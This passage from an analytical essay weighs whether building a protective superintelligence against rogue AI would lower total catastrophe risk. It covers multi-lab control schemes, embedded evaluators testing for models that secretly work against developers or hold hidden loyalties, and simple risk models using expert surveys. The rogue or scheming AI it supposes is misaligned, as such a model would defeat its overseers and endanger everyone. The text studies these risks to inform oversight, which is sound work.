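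Legitimacy would also affect how well the defender worked. Governments are more likely to let it into hospitals and power stations if they have a say in what it does. China would have no say in a network run by the Five Eyes and might treat it as a hostile weapon, which would add to the race between builders. A joint project that included China would be better in this respect, but China and the United States would first have to agree on far more than they did in 2026. Bengio mentioned CERN, the European physics laboratory, as an example of an organisation that governments set up by treaty and fund at arm's length, but CERN does not control a weapon, as a joint defender project would.

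### The trade-off between leaks and capture

More laboratories mean more places where someone could steal the ASI, but they can also make it harder for one person to take control. The figures below are only illustrative, and they assume that events at one laboratory do not affect the others.

Suppose each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of leaking the system. One laboratory leaks it with a probability of 5 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five does is

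1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent.

Suppose also that each laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of capture, meaning that someone takes control of it in order to misuse the ASI. With one laboratory, the risk of misuse is 20 per cent. If the ASI can act only when three of five laboratories agree, somebody has to capture at least three:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 6 per cent.

The network reduces the risk of misuse by 14 percentage points but raises the risk of a leak by 18. Requiring the laboratories' joint approval does not make a leak less dangerous, because a thief would bypass it.

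Under Bengio's 2023 proposal, each laboratory would have its own comparable AI and would not need this kind of joint approval. If one AI went wrong, the others would oppose it. The chance that somebody captured at least one of the five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The network would depend on the other laboratories defeating the captured one or deterring it from attacking.

It may be better to keep the ASI in one place and give five organisations a vote on its use:

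| Arrangement | Leak | Misuse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Five laboratories, three must agree | 23% | 6% | 27% |
| One site, three of five organisations must agree | 5% | 6% | 11% |

The single site has the lowest total risk, but it gives up the protection Bengio cared about most, which is having other ASIs that could stop one that went rogue. The host country could also seize the site by force and ignore the vote, so the ASI would have to be impossible to use without approval from other countries.

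The laboratories' risks would probably be correlated. The laboratories might buy the same security software, answer to allied governments and hire from the same small group of experts. A war could lead all the member governments to take control of their laboratories at once. Someone who took control of one laboratory could use its AI to blackmail or deceive the staff of another.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an event that captures all five laboratories, and each laboratory's total risk is still 20 per cent. The chance of at least three being captured then rises from 6 to about 11 per cent. Shared causes lower the chance of a leak, however. If all five laboratories leaked in the same cases, that chance would be 5 per cent instead of 23. But because the laboratories would share their research, a spy in one could steal the work of all five, and each would probably be harder to protect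 than a laboratory that worked alone.

### Checks that would have to come first

Before anyone switched on a protective ASI, outsiders would have to inspect how its builders had trained it and whom it obeyed, because testing the finished system would not be enough. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

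Anthropic had gone furthest towards this by late 2026. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic's staff can discuss their work with these employees, except for customer data, privileged legal advice and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require METR to remove some kinds of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

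Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be independent of the company and should not own shares in it. But Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, for its evaluation and runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties.

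OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

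The previous month, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, regardless of who is right about these dismissals.

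These inspections were also aimed mainly at a different danger. Apollo's task at OpenAI is to find out whether a model might secretly work against its developer. A model that faithfully helped the developer's chief executive seize power would pass. To catch such a model, evaluators would have to look for hidden loyalties and check who could change its instructions, and those checks would have to cover the people who had invited them in.

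They would also need some power to act on what they found. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank regulator has legal powers, while METR can only publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the inspections may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the White House accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The European Union can order a company to restrict a model, but its AI Act exempts military projects.

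Joint authorisation would require several organisations to agree before the ASI could act. Its builders could encrypt the weights and split the key into five parts, so that any three could unlock them. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. But whoever unlocked the weights could copy them or give the ASI new orders, so the computers running it would also have to require fresh approval for each serious action, such as entering another country's networks. The organisations would have to approve responses to fast attacks in advance.

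By early December 2026, no company or government appeared to have put a leading model under shared control of this kind. The planned channel between the United States and China would let each country warn the other about an incident, but not give either a say over the other's AI. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the laws and institutions needed to stop one person, company or government from abusing an ASI could take years to negotiate and put in place.

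## Comparing building with not building, in numbers

Waiting for those laws would make a protective ASI harder to abuse, but a rogue AI might appear in the meantime. A simple model can be used to compare these dangers. Nobody knows the numbers that go into it, so it can't settle whether to build a protective ASI, but it shows how safe one would have to be for building it to reduce the total risk.

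### How safe is safe enough

Take a fixed period, such as the next 20 years, and count only catastrophes from which humanity would not recover. The model has five inputs, all of them probabilities:

- *r*₀ is the chance that a rogue ASI appears if nobody builds a protective one.
- *d*₀ is the chance that other defences then stop it.
- *r*₁ is the chance that a rogue ASI appears if somebody does build a protective one. It includes any extra risk from racing and theft.
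- *d*₁ is the chance that the protective ASI stops the rogue one.
- *m* is the chance that the protective ASI itself brings catastrophe, because it goes wrong or because someone misuses it.

If nobody builds a protective ASI, the risk of catastrophe is

*r*₀(1 − *d*₀).

If somebody does, the risk is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*₁(1 − *d*₁).

The factor (1 − *m*) is there because a rogue AI adds to the risk only if the protective ASI hasn't already caused a catastrophe. Building is safer when the second risk is smaller than the first, which means

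*m* × [1 − *r*₁(1 − *d*₁)] < *r*₀(1 − *d*₀) − *r*₁(1 − *d*₁).

Dividing both sides by the square bracket gives the largest acceptable *m*:

*m* < [*r*₀(1 − *d*₀) − *r*₁(1 − *d*₁)] / [1 − *r*₁(1 − *d*₁)].

Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary. In a low-risk case, a rogue ASI has a 10 per cent chance of appearing and other defences have an even chance of stopping it. Building a protective ASI raises the chance of a rogue one to 15 per cent, but the protective ASI stops it nine times out of ten. The limit on *m* is then

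(0.10 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.15 × 0.1) = 0.035 / 0.985 ≈ 3.6 per cent.

In a high-risk case, a rogue ASI has a 40 per cent chance of appearing whether or not anyone builds a defender. Other defences stop it only one time in ten, and the protective ASI again stops it nine times in ten:

(0.40 × 0.9 − 0.40 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.40 × 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.96 ≈ 33 per cent.

Two people could agree that a protective ASI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about building it, because they disagree about the danger it is meant to prevent.

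The limit cannot exceed the risk of not building. In the low-risk case that risk is 5 per cent, so even a defender that stopped every rogue AI would have to be at least 95 per cent safe. The limit can also be negative, in which case building adds risk even if the protective ASI is perfectly safe. This would happen in the low-risk case if racing raised *r*₁ above 50 per cent.

### Which inputs matter most

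The table changes one input of the low-risk case at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Range | Limit on *m* at the low end | Limit on *m* at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₀ | 5% to 20% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| *d*₀ | 20% to 80% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| *d*₁ | 70% to 99% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| *r*₁ | 10% to 30% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Over these ranges, the two inputs that describe a world without a protective ASI affect the comparison most. Research on the ASI itself would reveal little about either input, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to build one.

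Better ordinary defences weaken the case for building. If *d*₀ rose from 50 to 80 per cent, the risk without a protective ASI would fall from 5 to 2 per cent. Building a protective ASI with an *m* of 2 per cent instead would reduce the risk from 5 per cent to only about 3.5 per cent. If only one of these were possible, improving ordinary defences would be the better choice.

Racing seems to matter least, but only because the defender in this case stops 90 per cent of the extra rogue AIs. If it stopped 70 per cent and racing raised *r*₁ to 30 per cent, the risk from rogue AIs alone would be 9 per cent, and building would be a mistake however safe the defender was. Racing could also raise *m*. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are split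 among more competitors, a larger share goes into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be disastrous.

### When waiting is better

Passing the test above is not enough to justify building at once. In the high-risk case, the risk of never building is 36 per cent and *r*₁(1 − *d*₁) is 0.04. If *m* is 20 per cent today, the risk of building now is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.04 ≈ 23 per cent,

so building now is better than never building. But suppose that a year of research would reduce *m* to 5 per cent, and that the year carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. Waiting a year and then building gives

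0.02 + 0.98 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 11 per cent,

or less than half the risk of building now.

Waiting does not keep paying for ever. If every further year also cost 2 per cent and cut *m* by three-quarters, the total risk would be:

| Years of waiting | *m* when built | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 23.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 9.9% |

By the third year, so little of *m* is left to remove that the research no longer offsets the danger of waiting.

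If *w* is the risk during the wait and *m*′ is the value of *m* afterwards, waiting is better when

(1 − *w*)(1 − *m*′) > 1 − *m*.

The other inputs cancel out if waiting doesn't change them. If *m* is 20 per cent and waiting carries a 2 per cent risk, lowering *m* to 18 per cent is enough to justify waiting. Waiting is the worse choice if the year is very dangerous, since even lowering *m* from 20 to 5 per cent wouldn't justify a risk above 16 per cent. It is also the worse choice if *m* is already low. Lowering *m* from 3 to 2 per cent, for example, doesn't justify a 2 per cent risk.

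The remaining risk of waiting is that a rival gets ahead and builds something the protective ASI can't stop. In the one-year example, *r*₁(1 − *d*₁) would have to rise from 4 to more than 17 per cent to cancel the benefit of waiting. That could happen if the delay turned the strongest AI into the second strongest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone to do safety research, with a follower six months behind. It finds that the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, but this follows directly from the model's assumption that the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

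Standard investment theory predicts delay when an outcome is extremely uncertain, but Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that a race to be first can prevent that delay. A proposal to make everyone wait is therefore different from a proposal to wait alone. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A 14-year wait at 2 per cent a year would carry a total risk of about 25 per cent, which would rule out waiting in the example above. If slowing everyone down reduced the annual risk to 0.2 per cent, the total would be less than 3 per cent.

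### Formal work on timing

Binder (2021) worked out a continuous version of this rule in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*. His question is close to the one about a protective ASI, because he includes other malicious AI systems among the threats that a superintelligence could defend against. The best time to deploy it is when the proportional gain in its chance of success from waiting equals the background risk. If the background risk is *b* a year and safety work removes a share *k* of the deployment risk each year, this happens when the deployment risk has fallen to

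*b* / (*b* + *k*).

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the risk from building falls by a tenth each year, people should wait until the risk from building is about 1 per cent. If the background risk were 2 per cent a year, they should accept a 17 per cent risk from building, because each year of waiting would be much more dangerous.

The comparison also depends on dangers other than AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) concludes that delaying AI tends to reduce the total risk to humanity's survival if AI is dangerous compared with all other threats, and to increase it if AI is comparatively safe. He also warns of a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a delay and makes the eventual AI more dangerous.

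The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much more permissive answer by counting years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy when

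(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That figure has little bearing on a protective ASI. It depends almost entirely on the extra centuries of life, which an ASI built only to fight rogue AIs would not provide. With a gain of 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33 per cent. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who are already alive, so the calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had planned to work out which timing would minimise existential risk, but had left this out to limit the paper's length. He had argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

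Bostrom finds that when launching later is an option, the best delay is often a few years. A short wait is best when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits are best when progress is somewhere in between. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances, but Bostrom does not simply recommend speed.

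Bostrom often favours moving quickly until an AI system is ready and then pausing for months or a few years before using it, which is his most useful suggestion for a protective ASI. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system instead of weaker substitutes. A protective ASI would be finished but left switched off during the pause, so the risk *w* would include theft. Bostrom also acknowledges that the world may become more dangerous at about that time.

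How much a pause would achieve depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) starts from guesses by the AI Futures Project about the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In these guesses, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, which falls to about 40 per cent if governments cap each company's risk. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce that drop, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of the later danger.

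In his most promising plan, a company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This reduces the risk of catastrophe to 8 per cent even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as he calculated. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive, no plan could meet his monthly limit on risk without a delay of more than 12 months, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up. The people deciding whether to wait would not know in advance whether safety research would be productive enough.

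### What experts have estimated

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI venues how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 2023 survey's figures, and Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the December 2024 figures, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

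Two other groups asked about smaller catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel for the chance that AI kills more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period this century. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower threshold, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

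| Who answered | When | Estimate | Nearest term in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *r*₀(1 − *d*₀) |
| AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | *r*₀(1 − *d*₀) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | May–June 2026 | Median 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | *r*₀(1 − *d*₀) |
| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Over 10% within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of risk | *r*₀(1 − *d*₀) |
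| AI Futures Project, as used by Gan | 2026 | 75% at full speed, 40% with capped risk | *m* |

None of these measures an input directly. Respondents were not asked to assume that nobody builds a protective ASI, or that a strict treaty is in force. Anyone who expects companies to build ASI regardless would include the danger from those ASIs in their answer, which would mix *r*₀ with *r*₁ and *m*. Saeri and colleagues asked what would happen with pragmatic safety measures, and the experts still put several risks above 10 per cent, including dangerous AI capabilities and cyber attacks. But those measures fell far short of a global ban, and the question covered far more than rogue ASI.

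The answers also combine the chance of a rogue AI with the chance of stopping it. An estimate of 10 per cent could mean that a rogue ASI has a 10 per cent chance of appearing and nothing can stop it, or that it has a 50 per cent chance of appearing and defences stop it 80 per cent of the time. If building a protective ASI made a rogue one 1.5 times as likely to appear, and the protective ASI stopped 90 per cent of rogue ones, the limit on *m* would be 8.6 per cent under the first reading and 2.7 per cent under the second.

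The AI Futures Project's figures come closer to measuring *m*, because they are about losing control of the leading companies' own systems. But those companies would be racing to build general-purpose AI, and a project designed for safety might do better. If *m* were 40 per cent, building would fail the test in both the low-risk and the high-risk case.

Estimates also vary greatly with who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard about AI risk, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 10 per cent of those invited replied, and staff of the leading companies were probably under-represented. Some people who have worked at these companies give high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník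 velkých AI laboratoří*). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, told followers in September 2026 that it was above 10 per cent within a decade (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). People who work on AI safety have thought about the danger more than most, but many chose the work because they were already worried.

Other experts may know too little about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton thinks a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is not unreasonable, but says "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

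The surveys are still somewhat useful because the limit on *m* can't exceed the risk of not building. Anyone who puts that risk at 10 per cent should therefore want strong evidence that *m* is below 10 per cent, which no published estimate provides.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats all catastrophes as equally bad. But a rogue AI might kill a tenth of humanity before people stopped it, while a protective ASI that went wrong might kill everyone, because its builders would have made it stronger than any opponent. If the ASI's failure were ten times as bad as the rogue AI's attack, the limit in the low-risk case would fall from 3.6 to about 0.35 per cent. If the ASI's most likely failure were a dictatorship, and someone considered that half as bad as a rogue AI's victory, the limit would rise to about 7 per cent.

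Multiplying averages can also give the wrong risk, because a rogue AI is most likely to appear in a world that is bad at stopping it. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is careful or careless. In a careful world, a rogue ASI has a 2 per cent chance of appearing and defences stop it 90 per cent of the time. In a careless one, the figures are 18 and 10 per cent. The averages are the same as in the low-risk case, 10 and 50 per cent, but the risk without a protective ASI is

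0.5 × (0.02 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.18 × 0.9) = 8.2 per cent

instead of 5. This seems to favour building, but a careless world would probably build a careless defender. If the defender and the rogue AI came from similar training, they might even share the same fault, and the defender would be most likely to fail just when people needed it.

A lower total risk also does not give anyone the right to impose that risk on others. The builders of an ASI with an *m* of 3 per cent would expose about eight billion people to that risk, most of them without their consent. People would reasonably disagree about the timing. Bostrom points out that people who are old or ill have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Even among AI researchers, more than half of those in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the most advanced development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound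 alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

The people best placed to estimate *m* would be the builders, who have reasons to want a low number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a large enough market, companies race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A government that fears being destroyed might also take a large risk. In Binder's model, a government that thought it had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year would accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent to deploy a superintelligence, though the right limit for humanity as a whole would be 1 per cent. Publishing a safety method could then do harm if it reduced the risk enough for that government to deploy a superintelligence that was still too dangerous for everyone else.

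Builders can be badly wrong without any such motive. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. If the builders of a protective ASI underestimated *m* by the same factor of 2.5, an estimate of 3 per cent would mean a true value of 7.5 per cent, twice the limit in the low-risk case. Even in the high-risk case, their estimate would have to be below about 13 per cent for the true value to stay within the limit of 33. Independent assessors with nothing to gain from the launch should therefore estimate *m*, and the builders should go ahead only if that would still be the right decision with *m* much higher than estimated.
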